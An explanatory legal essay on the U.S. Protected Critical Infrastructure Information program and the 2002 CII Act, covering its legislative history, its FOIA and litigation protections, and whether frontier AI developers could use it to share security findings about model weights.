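# The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program and AI developers' security disclosures

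## What the program is and why an AI developer might want it

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program lets the United States government receive and protect information about the security of systems the country depends on. Congress created it through the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 (the CII Act). Companies and other holders of such information may voluntarily give it to the Department of Homeland Security, which keeps what qualifies out of public-records releases, civil lawsuits and regulatory use. In 2025 and 2026, the question arose whether companies that develop advanced AI models could use the program too.

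An AI developer's security team might test the storage that holds its best model and find that an intruder with one ordinary engineer's login could copy the model out. The company can close the gap within days, but it cannot find out alone whether a foreign intelligence service already knows the route. A federal agency might be able to tell it, so the company would like to send the agency the test report. Its lawyers hesitate because others could obtain the report once it is in a federal file. A journalist or a competitor might request it under public-records law. If a theft happens later and customers sue, the customers' lawyers will want the report as proof that the company knew about the gap, and a regulator might want it for much the same reason.

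This developer is hypothetical. There is no public record of a frontier AI developer, meaning one that builds the most capable models, making a PCII submission. Any account of what the program would do for one therefore has to apply the legal texts to the facts, and there is no public ruling on an AI company's submission to check it against.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, runs the program through a small PCII Program Office. To use it, the company would mark its report with an *express statement* that it submits the information voluntarily and expects protection under the CII Act, and would certify that the information is not customarily public. If the report qualifies, according to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*, the government will not release it under the Freedom of Information Act or similar state and local laws,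 and will not use it directly in civil litigation or as the basis for regulatory action. The Act's wording limits each protection. Federal, state and local analysts may still use the report to study threats and vulnerabilities and to plan for recovery after an attack.

The agency shares its initials with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress passed that law to protect the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", roughly the technical details of attacks and the means of blocking them. Its definitions are in section 1501 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, while the CII Act is in sections 671 to 674. To avoid confusion, it is better to call the law the 2015 information-sharing act and keep "CISA" for the agency.

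### Public-records requests and three exemptions

The lawyers' first worry is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966. Barczewski (2024) explains in a Congressional Research Service overview, *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, that a federal agency must give its records to anyone who requests them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and that a requester who is refused can sue in federal court. The exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. Since 2016, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if a law prohibits the disclosure.

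Three of the nine matter for a company in the developer's position.

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified, under an executive order, in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. Importance to national security is not enough by itself. A weakness in the storage of a powerful AI model might matter a great deal to the country's defense, but exemption 1 does not protect a private company's report about it until an official classifies the report. Barczewski notes that the order lets agencies classify a previously undisclosed document even after someone requests it, with the personal involvement of senior officials. PCII status is separate from classification. CISA's *PCII Program Outreach Products Catalog* (2025) lists a 2005 Homeland Security directive on "sensitive but unclassified" information, which is the kind of information PCII is. To see PCII,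 an official needs training, homeland security duties and a need to know the particular information. CISA's published conditions do not include a security clearance. PCII is therefore easier to share with a state official or a contractor than a secret document would be, but it is also less tightly controlled.

Exemption 4 seems to fit the developer's report best. It protects trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that comes from a person outside government and is "privileged or confidential". Courts have argued for decades over what "confidential" means. In 1974, the federal appeals court in Washington adopted a test that treated information as confidential if its release would probably cause the submitter substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in *Food Marketing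 Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

An unpublished report on a company's own security would probably meet the 2019 test, so exemption 4 would address much of the lawyers' worry about records requests without the PCII program. But exemption 4 alone allows the agency to withhold the report without requiring it to. A separate criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, forbids officials to disclose much of the same material without legal authority, but Barczewski reports that some commentators doubt whether the two still cover the same material after the 2019 decision. Exemption 4 also applies only to records requests, so it does not protect the report from a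 plaintiff who wants it as evidence or a regulator who already has it.

Exemption 3 applies where another statute specifically keeps information from disclosure, as separate laws do for tax returns and patent applications. A court must decide whether the other statute is of the right type and whether the record falls within it. The CII Act is of the right type. It provides that qualifying information "shall be exempt from disclosure" under FOIA, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Homeland Security Law Contains New Exemption 3 Statute* (2003) classed it as an exemption 3 statute two months after enactment. Statutes enacted after October 2009 generally have to cite exemption 3 expressly to qualify, but the CII Act is older. Because Congress has already decided to exempt this information, nobody has to weigh the harm of release or ask how the company treats its commercial secrets. The only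 remaining question is whether the record is the kind of information the CII Act covers.

### What counts as critical infrastructure information

eCFR's *§ 29.2 Definitions* collects the program's definitions, which build on one another. *Critical infrastructure* means systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital to the United States that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. An electricity grid is the standard example. A *protected system* directly or indirectly affects the viability of a critical infrastructure facility. It may be a service, a procedure or a computer system, and the definition expressly includes software and stored data. The control software at a power station can therefore be a protected system even though it is not itself the infrastructure.

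*Critical infrastructure information*, or CII, is information that relates to the security of critical infrastructure or protected systems and is not customarily in the public domain. It includes information about attacks and threats, about past or planned operational problems and their solutions, and about a system's ability to resist attack. The regulation lists vulnerability assessments, security testing and risk audits in this last category, and the developer's report clearly belongs there too. It is much harder to say whether the storage described in the report is part of critical infrastructure or a protected system, and whether the program applies to AI developers depends mostly on the answer.

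CII and PCII differ in status, and the same document can change from one to the other. An electricity company's audit of its own control room is CII while it is in the company's files, but the CII Act does not protect it there. It becomes *protected* critical infrastructure information once the company has voluntarily submitted it with an express statement and the PCII Program Office has validated it, which means deciding that it meets the Act's requirements. The law presumes protection until the office decides. The Act covers only submissions to Homeland Security, so if a company simply emails its audit to another department, outside the program's channels, the audit does not become PCII.

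### Model weights and the states that want them

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called its *weights*, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, defined weights in a 2024 report as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training can cost enormous sums in computing power, data and research, but the product is a set of files. RAND called the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for that work, and the developer's own safeguards and account bans do not apply to the copy.

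The case that foreign governments would try to steal AI developers' models rests partly on inference and partly on past incidents. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that China could use stolen models to strengthen its military and hacking operations and to speed up its own AI research. Chinese developers could also transfer a stolen model's abilities to smaller, cheaper models, and so get around American export controls on advanced chips. The article's main concern is models that developers use internally and have not released, because outsiders can't get access to them by buying a subscription. It also cites a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system and the 2024 prosecution of a former Google employee over AI trade secrets, though neither was a theft of frontier model weights by a state.

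Better evidence of demand for American models came in September 2026, when NSA, CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other firms had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Companies that go to this much trouble for a model's outputs have an obvious use for its weights, although distillation does not involve taking the weights and the advisory does not report weight theft.

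Outsiders have difficulty judging how well AI developers guard their weights, and what has come out is not reassuring. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to an account of that story, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3. The companies seem aware of the problem. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes them recruiting from the American intelligence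 services.

AI developers can learn what the government knows by recruiting former spies or by asking the government directly. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared four ways to improve security at AI developers, ranging from binding federal standards to voluntary cooperation. Under the voluntary approach, it suggested that agencies share intelligence with developers and give them access to government penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in) and personnel vetting. It rated this approach lowest of the four for the security it would achieve and among the lightest for the burden on industry. The PCII program fits the voluntary approach as a way to make developers less afraid to describe their weaknesses to the people who might help. The program does not guarantee that help, since nothing in the CII Act requires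 CISA to investigate a submission or test the submitter's defenses.

PCII status limits what officials and litigants may legally do with a document, but it does not fix the gap in the developer's storage or make anything harder to steal. The rules also apply mainly to the government. In *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection*, CISA tells submitters that protection covers the information the government holds, not the copy they keep. The regulations go further on one point, because their definition of direct use in a civil action includes copies the submitter has retained. A company that fears a lawsuit would want advice on how to reconcile CISA's guidance with the regulations. The Act's criminal penalty, up to a year in prison, applies to federal officers and employees who knowingly disclose protected information.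 If the two people who described the security reviews to the *Financial Times* work outside the government, that penalty would not have applied to them even if the reviews had been entirely PCII.

### Two kinds of AI security information

A developer might have two quite different things to submit, and they run into different difficulties.

*Weight-security information* concerns the developer's own defenses, including how the company stores its weights, who can reach them, what its tests have found, which weaknesses remain and what intrusions it has suffered. The report in the opening example is of this kind, as are the reviews that reached the *Financial Times*. Companies rarely publish such material and have good reason to keep it confidential for as long as possible, so it should easily meet the requirement that CII not be customarily public. The link to infrastructure is harder to establish,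 because the weights are a private company's product and someone has to explain why their security counts as the security of critical infrastructure or of a system that affects it.

*Software vulnerabilities* are flaws in programs, very often ones that one outside organization wrote and another runs. An AI developer may find them in its suppliers' products, and it may also have models that look for them. The Cipher Brief's article, from the first half of 2025, described companies using models to probe networks and identify flaws. The link to infrastructure can be easy to show. For example, if the faulty program controls pumps at a water plant, information about the flaw concerns the plant's security. Secrecy is harder to manage because the program's maker has to learn of the flaw to repair it, and the plants that run the program need a warning. The developer therefore usually wants the information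 to reach them in the right order, before it reaches attackers. The CII Act allows some of this sharing. Under section 673 of the U.S. Code (2024), the government may warn companies or the public about threats to critical infrastructure if it takes appropriate steps to protect the identity of a voluntary source and any proprietary information.

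## How Congress came to shield infrastructure information, 1998 to 2002

In the 1990s, the companies that ran banks, telephone networks and power grids had much the same reasons for withholding security reports from the government as the hypothetical AI developer's lawyers. President Clinton set up a commission in July 1996 to assess the weaknesses of these systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*, the commission found in 1997 that companies feared damage to their reputations and competitive positions, costly investigations, and liability if the government disclosed their confidential information. The commission still wanted companies to share information, because an analyst who sees reports from many companies may recognize an attack that looks like an isolated fault to each of them.

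The commission briefly discussed a new exemption 3 statute, but the Clinton administration never took a formal position on one. Its 1998 directive on infrastructure protection ordered studies of liability and other legal obstacles, and encouraged industries to form centers for sharing information. But in April 2001 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported very little or no formal flow of information from companies to federal agencies. The director of the National Infrastructure Protection Center, the FBI unit that was supposed to receive the information, partly blamed uncertainty about FOIA. The auditors found another reason: nobody had agreed on what information the government needed.

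The same center had been much more confident in 1998, when its head told a Senate subcommittee that existing law protected what companies submitted and that their perception of the risk was "flawed". Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, quoted this testimony in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2003) as evidence that companies had never needed a new law. The two statements can both be true, because a company that doubts the law will withhold its report even if the doubt is unjustified. But they don't settle whether Congress needed to change the law or explain it better.

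### The Critical Mass test

Existing law protected companies more than their complaints suggest, mainly because of a case about nuclear power. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reports on the construction and operation of nuclear plants, which a consortium of plant operators had written and voluntarily given to the regulator. The regulator refused under exemption 4, and the project sued. Under the 1974 test, the regulator had to prove that release would do harm. A trial court twice ruled for the regulator, and each time a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back for better evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992).

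In August 1992 the full appeals court voted seven to four to limit the 1974 test to information that companies must give the government. It set a simpler rule for voluntary submissions, which Exemption 4 covers if the information is "of a kind that the provider would not customarily release to the public". The court reasoned that after a disclosure, an agency can still demand information that a company is required to supply, but a company that volunteers information can stop cooperating. The court treated the nuclear reports as voluntary because the regulator had not used its power to compel them.

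An electricity company that volunteered an unpublished study of its own weaknesses would have had a good claim under *Critical Mass*, but its lawyers would still have had some reasons for doubt. The court had not defined "voluntary", and the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) advised agencies to treat most business information they received as required. Even an informal demand could make a submission required if the company had to meet it to win a contract or a government benefit. Few other appeals courts adopted the distinction between voluntary and required submissions. The agency also had to prove in court that the company customarily kept such information from the public, so the company depended on officials to make its case well.

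A 1987 executive order gave companies some help by requiring an agency to notify them when it thought it might have to release their confidential business information. A company could object and then sue to prevent release, but only after a request arrived, perhaps years after the company had sent its report. In 2002, *Critical Mass* was the leading rule for voluntary submissions, though the Supreme Court's 2019 decision rejected it too, as FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) explains.

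### The Year 2000 law

In the late 1990s, many computer systems could not handle dates after 1999 and would read 2000 as 1900. Companies needed to tell one another which products failed, but feared that their statements would be used in lawsuits. In October 1998 Congress passed the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), which made it harder to sue over such statements and gave companies a temporary antitrust exemption for working together on repairs.

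Under one part of the law, a federal agency could issue a "special year 2000 data gathering request", which companies did not have to answer. If a company did answer, its response was exempt from FOIA and the agency could not pass it to third parties. Neither the government nor a private party could use it, "directly or indirectly", in a civil lawsuit. The company could waive these protections, and anyone who obtained the same information by other legal means could still use it.

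The CII Act has the same basic design as the 1998 law, including the exception for information that someone obtains independently, but it is much broader. The 1998 protections began with an agency's request about a single technical fault, while under the CII Act a company can start the process itself and submit information about almost any threat to infrastructure. The later law is weaker in one respect, because it bars only direct use of the submitted information in civil actions.

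### September 11 and the two bills of 2002

Members of Congress soon tried to extend the idea to computer security in general. Bills in 2000 would have exempted voluntarily provided cybersecurity information from FOIA and kept it out of civil suits, but none got out of committee. In 2001 Senators Robert Bennett and Jon Kyl offered a version that also covered physical security and used the term "critical infrastructure information". Neither it nor a House bill got out of committee, despite qualified support from the Bush administration.

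The attacks of September 11, 2001 made the argument for secrecy more persuasive and led to a bill that could include the proposal. In June 2002 President Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security. One sentence in his draft exempted from FOIA anything that a non-federal source voluntarily gave the department about "infrastructure vulnerabilities or other vulnerabilities to terrorism". It defined none of these terms. According to Leahy, the administration proposed a much longer version on July 10, with limits on civil suits, criminal penalties for officials and an override of state disclosure laws. A House committee included similar provisions in its homeland security bill, H.R. 5005.

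In the Senate, Leahy and Carl Levin, both Democrats, negotiated a narrower text with Bennett, a Republican. The Governmental Affairs Committee unanimously added it to the Senate bill, S. 2452, on July 25. Bennett told the committee that the administration had endorsed the compromise, and that industry groups had said it would let them share information without fear of its reaching competitors. The two bills differed on these points:

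| | House bill (H.R. 5005) | Senate bill (S. 2452) |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | "Information" about attacks, weaknesses, security tests, operational problems and repairs, including the submitter's identity | "Records" about weaknesses and threats, such as attacks, response and recovery |
| What counts as voluntary | Homeland Security has not used legal power to compel the submission; certain securities filings and regulatory submissions do not count | Homeland Security has no authority requiring the record, and the company does not use it to meet a legal duty or gain a permit, grant or other benefit |
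| Civil lawsuits | No direct use by government or private parties without the submitter's written consent, if the submission was in good faith | No bar |
| State and local disclosure laws | Overridden for information received from Homeland Security | No override for information obtained independently of Homeland Security |
| Criminal penalties | Up to a year in prison, a fine and removal from office for federal employees who knowingly disclose without authority | None |

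Leahy argued that the House bill, which protected "information," could keep secret a federal analyst's assessment of a whole industry if it contained information from one company's report. The Senate bill protected "records," which he said covered only the document the company had supplied. The Senate bill also required the department to release any part of a record that it could separate from the exempt material.

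The definition of "voluntary" in the Senate bill, S. 2452, would have denied protection to records in which a company disclosed a violation in return for a lighter penalty. For ordinary voluntary submissions, the bill would essentially have written *Critical Mass* into the new department's law, which could have ended the differences between courts. It would also have required Congress's auditor to count the companies that used the protection and the requests for access that the government refused.

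S. 2452 never reached the Senate floor. After the November 2002 elections, the Senate accepted large parts of the House bill to create the department quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (2003) found that Congress adopted the House provisions on infrastructure information word for word, with relatively little attention to their effect on FOIA. Bush signed the law on November 25.

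### The case against secrecy and the owners' reply

The American Civil Liberties Union, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Society of Professional Journalists and other groups opposed the House text. They argued that exemption 4 already protected any information that deserved it. Some conservatives agreed. Mark Tapscott of the Heritage Foundation wrote in *The Washington Post* that nobody had produced one example of vital information that FOIA would have forced the government to release.

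The groups were more worried about what companies might hide. The House definition extended to conduct that "harms interstate commerce", and the bill protected information submitted for any "informational purpose". A company could also start the process by labeling its own document. Environmental groups pointed to chemical plants, which have to report the dangerous substances they store and release, and asked whether neighbors would lose access to those facts if a plant also sent them to Homeland Security. Congress had handled a similar conflict more narrowly in 1999, when it exempted plants' worst-case accident studies from FOIA. The rule that followed let people read paper copies in federal reading rooms, for up to ten plants a month.

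Leahy gave the example of a factory that leaks arsenic into groundwater. If its owner described the leak in a protected submission, people who had drunk the water could not use that document in a lawsuit. The Environmental Protection Agency could build a case from its own evidence, but Leahy expected the company to delay the agency in court by disputing where the evidence had come from.

The law partly answers this objection. Independently obtained information remains available for any lawful use, and submitting facts to Homeland Security does not satisfy a duty to report them elsewhere. The House committee also stated in its report that the protection did not cover information required under health, safety or environmental law. A chemical plant therefore can't escape its reporting duties by sending the same information to Homeland Security. The objection is stronger where a company has no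 duty to report and outsiders do not know what to look for, as with an internal study of a danger that no inspector has noticed.

The criminal penalties raised another concern, which applies directly to software flaws. Leahy imagined an internet provider telling the government about a weakness its competitors shared. Officials who feared prosecution might hesitate to warn the other providers. It helps that the Act allows warnings, but officials still have to judge what they can safely say, possibly in a hurry. Some groups also saw the penalties as a way to silence whistleblowers.

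Infrastructure owners replied that they did not intend to evade the law, but needed to know whether their reports would be kept confidential before they sent them. Under exemption 4, an agency did not have to consider whether a report was confidential until somebody requested it. The agency could then defend withholding the report without consulting the company, if it thought it had enough information. Owners wanted a statute that removed this discretion. They also wanted it to override state disclosure laws, because Homeland Security would need to share reports with state officials.

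This is a good argument for a fixed FOIA exemption, but both bills contained one, and it is a weaker argument for the other parts of the House bill. Even the owners, who preferred the House version, called the Senate text a workable compromise. Kenneth Watson, who led a cross-industry security group, testified in July 2002 for a narrow exemption limited to threats and vulnerabilities. The bar on civil use came from a separate fear that plaintiffs would use a company's disclosures against it, and *Critical Mass* did not protect against that.

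### Attempts to narrow the Act

Opponents began trying to replace the new provisions within weeks. S. 6, introduced in the Senate on January 7, 2003, revived the language of S. 2452 and went to the Judiciary Committee. On March 12, Leahy introduced the Restoration of Freedom of Information Act, or Restore FOIA, with Levin and three other senators. He called the 2002 provisions the most severe weakening of FOIA in its 36-year history. His bill would have replaced them with the compromise text from the previous summer, without the bar on civil use, the criminal penalties or the override of state law.

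The Senate took no major action on the bill after its introduction, according to ProPublica's *Restoration of Freedom of Information Act of 2003*. A House companion followed in June, and ProPublica lists its last major action on July 2. Leahy tried again in March 2005, this time with Levin, Joseph Lieberman and Russell Feingold, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Senate bill aims to limit homeland security secrecy* (2005). None of these bills became law.

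## What the 2002 Act protects and what it leaves open

The CII Act protects almost the same things today as it did in November 2002, because every attempt to narrow it failed. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2024), differs from the original, the U.S. Congress' *CII Act of 2002* (2002), mainly in section numbers, cross-references and agency names. The only substantive addition to the section that contains the protections is a sentence about whistleblowers, which Congress added in 2012.

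The Act occupies four sections of title 6. Section 671 defines terms, and section 672 lets the President or the Secretary of Homeland Security designate a program to receive the information. Section 673 contains all the protections and most of their limits. Section 674 concerns lawsuits to enforce the Act. Homeland Security supplied much of the detail in a regulation that it completed in 2006 and explained in the Federal Register (2006). CISA reissued the regulation in December 2022 with changes it called non-substantive in the Federal Register (2022), so the department's 2006 reasons still explain the current wording.

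### The information the Act covers

After the opening requirement that CII be non-public and related to infrastructure security, the definition, now in section 650 of the U.S. Code, lists three kinds of information:

- Actual, potential or threatened interference with a system, including its compromise or incapacitation, through a physical or computer-based attack or similar conduct. The conduct must violate the law, harm interstate commerce, or threaten public health or safety.
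- The system's ability to resist such interference. This includes past or planned estimates of its vulnerability, security tests and risk audits.
- Past or planned operational problems and solutions, such as repair, recovery, insurance and continuity, to the extent that they relate to such interference.

An electricity company's log of attempted break-ins at a substation belongs to the first kind, a consultant's estimate of how long the fence would delay an intruder to the second, and a plan for replacing a sabotaged transformer to the third. The repair record for a transformer that wore out would be harder to fit into the definition, because nobody attacked it.

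In the statute, only a dash connects the opening requirement to the list of three kinds of information. The regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006), instead uses the words "including documents, records or other information concerning", which makes the three kinds look like examples. A court could still read the statute's list as complete. This would not matter for most security reports, because the second kind is so broad.

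Under the first half of the definition, a *protected system* must "directly or indirectly" affect the viability of an infrastructure facility. The second half "includes" any physical or computer-based system, down to single hardware components. It makes more sense to read the second half as a list of the forms such a system can take, with a link to a facility always required, because on its own it would cover every laptop in the country. Whether an AI developer's submission is protected could depend on how indirect that link can be, which neither the Act nor the regulation limits.

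Under the regulation, information is in the public domain if someone "lawfully, properly, and regularly" discloses it broadly to the public. A document that a thief posts online would not seem to meet that description. The regulation also excludes "business sensitive" information from the public domain, even if no one can show that its release could do substantial harm to the submitter's competitive position. The language about substantial harm is close to that of the 1974 test for exemption 4. Homeland Security had therefore dropped the need to prove competitive harm in its own program 13 years before the Supreme Court did so for FOIA.

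Protection also extends to material "reasonably necessary" to explain the information or put it in context. In 2006, Homeland Security rejected a commenter's request that companies be required to mark which parts of a document qualify. Unlike the rejected Senate bill, the Act does not itself require the department to release the parts it could separate. Adams (2006), in *DHS Fails to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, complained that the final rule let companies restrict access to information the public needed for its health and safety. Her organization, OMB Watch, accepted that some infrastructure information needs protection. The broad protection of surrounding material is a good reason to take her complaint seriously, since that material might be useful to neighbors without helping an attacker.

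### When a submission is voluntary

The Act protects only voluntary submissions. Section 671 of the U.S. Code defines a submission as voluntary if the company makes it "in the absence of [Homeland Security's] exercise of legal authority to compel" it.

If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission orders a power company to write a security report, and the company then chooses to send a copy to Homeland Security, the second submission is voluntary. Homeland Security's copy can therefore become PCII, while the commission's copy remains subject to the rules that already applied to it. Four commenters on the regulation wanted to disqualify information that another agency had compelled. The department replied that the statute did not support them, and its reading on this point follows the text closely.

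The definition also depends on whether Homeland Security uses its power to demand a report. If an official who could demand one only asks for it, the company's answer is still voluntary. The rejected Senate bill would have denied protection in that case.

The exclusion for licensing and regulation is less clear. The Act does not treat information as voluntary if someone submitted it or relied on it "as a basis for making licensing or permitting determinations, or during regulatory proceedings", but it does not specify whose determinations or proceedings. Homeland Security interpreted the exclusion to cover only its own, and the regulation defines a *regulatory proceeding* as an administrative proceeding in which the department is "the adjudicating entity". A chemical company that gave a study to a state permit board can therefore still submit it to Homeland Security as voluntary information.

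The department argued that the Act uses "voluntary" throughout to describe submissions to Homeland Security, so an exception to that term should have the same scope. It added that its staff had no way to find out whether any other federal, state or local body had ever received or relied on the information. This is a strong practical reason for the narrow reading. But Congress wrote "such agency's" in the main definition and left those words out of the exclusion, which suggests that it may have meant the exclusion to cover other agencies too. If a court took that view, the chemical company's study would lose its protection.

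The other exclusion applies only in lawsuits under the securities laws, where "voluntary" does not cover certain documents that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission or federal banking regulators, or writings that accompanied an offer or sale of securities. A company that misled investors in a sales document therefore cannot keep that document out of the investors' fraud case by sending it to Homeland Security.

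The regulation treats a submission as voluntary even if the company wants something in return, such as a grant to secure its facilities. It treats applications under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law on anti-terrorism technology, the same way. The Senate bill was stricter here too.

The department judges whether a submission is voluntary as of the time the company makes it. A 2004 interim rule had allowed information to lose protection if the law later required companies to submit it. Homeland Security removed that provision in 2006, noting that the Act's exclusion uses the past tense. The department can still use a new legal power to demand similar information, but it cannot release the documents it already holds as PCII. A later reporting law would therefore not expose what companies had already volunteered, which matters in a field that Congress may soon regulate.

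### What officials and litigants may not do

Section 673 applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and protects the submitter's identity as well as the information. To get the section's six protections, a company must submit the information for a purpose such as analysis, warning or securing infrastructure, and attach the express statement.

The Act exempts PCII from FOIA. It also exempts PCII from rules on *ex parte* communications, which are private contacts between one side in a matter and the official who will decide it. Agency rules often require officials to disclose these contacts so that the other side can respond. Under the exemption, a company with a case before an official can tell that official about an urgent weakness without telling its opponent. The official may then hear something relevant to the case that the opponent cannot answer. The Act's limits on how officials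 may use PCII should keep the official from deciding the case on that basis, but an outsider would have trouble checking. A related provision exempts these communications from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public.

The third protection covers civil lawsuits. If a company submitted information in good faith, no federal, state or local authority and no third party may use it "directly" in a civil action under federal or state law without the company's written consent. Some people suggested that this wording kept PCII out of a trial but still let plaintiffs obtain it in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. Homeland Security rejected that distinction in 2006. It considered discovery itself a direct use, and argued that companies would not cooperate if plaintiffs could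 obtain their submissions this way. The regulation therefore bars use in discovery as well as at trial, whether or not the United States is a party.

The word "directly" must still allow some indirect uses. A plaintiff might read a public warning that CISA based on a company's submission, inspect the company's equipment, and sue over what the inspection found. The plaintiff would have benefited from the submission without using it in the case.

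The "good faith" requirement adds little to the others. Under the regulation, a submission is in good faith if the information could reasonably count as CII, and validation settles the question conclusively. A company whose main motive is to keep a damaging report out of court would therefore seem to meet the requirement, as long as the report is about infrastructure security.

The fourth protection restricts federal employees, who may not use or disclose PCII for purposes outside the Act without the submitter's written consent. Although this provision does not contain the word "regulatory", Homeland Security inferred a bar on regulatory use from it and from the similar limits on state governments. Under the regulation, agencies may not use PCII for any "collateral regulatory purposes" unless both the submitter and the program's manager consent in writing. Another passage prohibits indirect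 use as well, so this bar is wider than the one on civil lawsuits. For example, an inspector who learns from PCII that a plant stores chemicals badly should not use that knowledge to plan an environmental inspection.

Some commenters doubted that an inspector could disregard such knowledge. The department answered only that it would consider the problem when deciding who should see a submission, and that companies could discuss restrictions with the program office beforehand. The regulation also does not define "collateral." A rule ordering pipeline companies to repair a dangerous weakness is regulation, but it shares the Act's purpose of securing infrastructure, so an official might argue that using PCII to write it is not collateral. The bar is therefore clearest when the information would be used to regulate something unrelated to security, such as tax or workplace safety, and least certain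 when it would be used by the company's own security regulator.

The fifth protection applies when Homeland Security passes the information to a state or local government. That government may not release it under a state or local disclosure law, or share it with anyone else without the submitter's written consent. It may use the information only to protect infrastructure and protected systems or to investigate and prosecute crimes. Homeland Security said in 2006 that these restrictions override contrary state law, and that states would benefit because the department could share more with them. The Act makes an exception for Congress but none for state legislatures, so a governor's security office could hold a report that the state's lawmakers have no right under the Act to see.

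Finally, a company does not waive a legal privilege or trade-secret protection by submitting information, although showing a document to outsiders can otherwise forfeit such rights. For example, if a company's lawyers wrote a confidential analysis of a break-in, the company can share it with Homeland Security and still claim attorney-client privilege against a plaintiff. The provision preserves only the rights the company already had, so submitting an ordinary engineering report does not make it privileged.

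### What the Act leaves open

The Act restricts how a submission can be used, but it gives the company no immunity for the conduct the submission describes. Suppose a water company submits a report admitting that its managers ignored warnings about a faulty control system, and the system later fails and makes people ill. The victims cannot use the protected report in court, but they can still sue. They can question witnesses, have an expert examine the equipment, and rely on maintenance records that the company created for other reasons.

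The Act's exception for independently obtained information expressly preserves this possibility. In its explanation, Homeland Security distinguished the opinions, evaluations and conclusions in a submission from facts that exist independently and that a litigant obtains elsewhere. The department said only that such facts "can present a different question", which gives little guidance when a fact appears in both the submission and the company's ordinary files. The status of copies the company kept is one of the harder parts of this problem for courts.

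The 2012 amendment applies the same principle to whistleblowers: permissible uses of independently obtained information include disclosures under the federal whistleblower law. A federal inspector who discovers a danger on a site visit can therefore report it even if the company has described it in a submission. The amendment is less helpful to an employee who knows of the danger only from PCII, because that employee did not obtain the information independently.

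A submission does not replace a report that the company owes to another agency, and that agency can use the report as it normally would. Officials may also use or disclose PCII itself, without the submitter's consent, "in furtherance of an investigation or the prosecution of a criminal act." The Act does not limit this exception to federal crimes or to crimes by outsiders, so prosecutors could use a submission against the company that made it, or against managers whose possible crimes it describes. Under the regulation, state, local and foreign governments can receive PCII for criminal cases if a federal law enforcement official coordinates the disclosure.

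Federal officials may also give PCII to either house of Congress, to a committee with jurisdiction over the subject, and to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. They don't need the submitter's consent, but the regulation requires them to notify the program in writing at the time. Section 673 has no express rule about what Congress may do with the information afterward, so the Act offers limited reassurance to a company that fears a public hearing. The regulation separately permits disclosure to Homeland Security's inspector general.

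If an official breaks the rules, the company cannot sue under the Act, because section 674 provides that nothing in it creates a private right of action. The company must rely on the government to prosecute or dismiss the official. Commenters on the regulation wanted penalties for state employees and contractors as well, but Homeland Security concluded that it had no authority to extend the Act's criminal provision to them. It promised instead to ask state and local governments, in their agreements with the program, to handle violations under their own criminal laws or codes of conduct. A company's protection against a leak at the state level therefore depends partly on these agreements, which it does not write and may never see.

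### What the Act adds to exemption 4

When Congress passed the Act, supporters could argue that exemption 4 was too uncertain for companies to rely on. The Supreme Court removed much of that uncertainty in 2019, in a case that began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each grocery store had received through the food-stamp program from 2005 to 2010. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the figures. The trial judge accepted that disclosure could cause some competitive harm but did not find that the harm would be substantial, and ordered the department to release the figures.

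The department did not appeal. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade association for grocers, took over the case and won. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, Justice Gorsuch reasoned that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress wrote FOIA in 1966, and that the word did not require proof of substantial harm. Five other justices joined him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019). The dissenters would have required proof of some harm.

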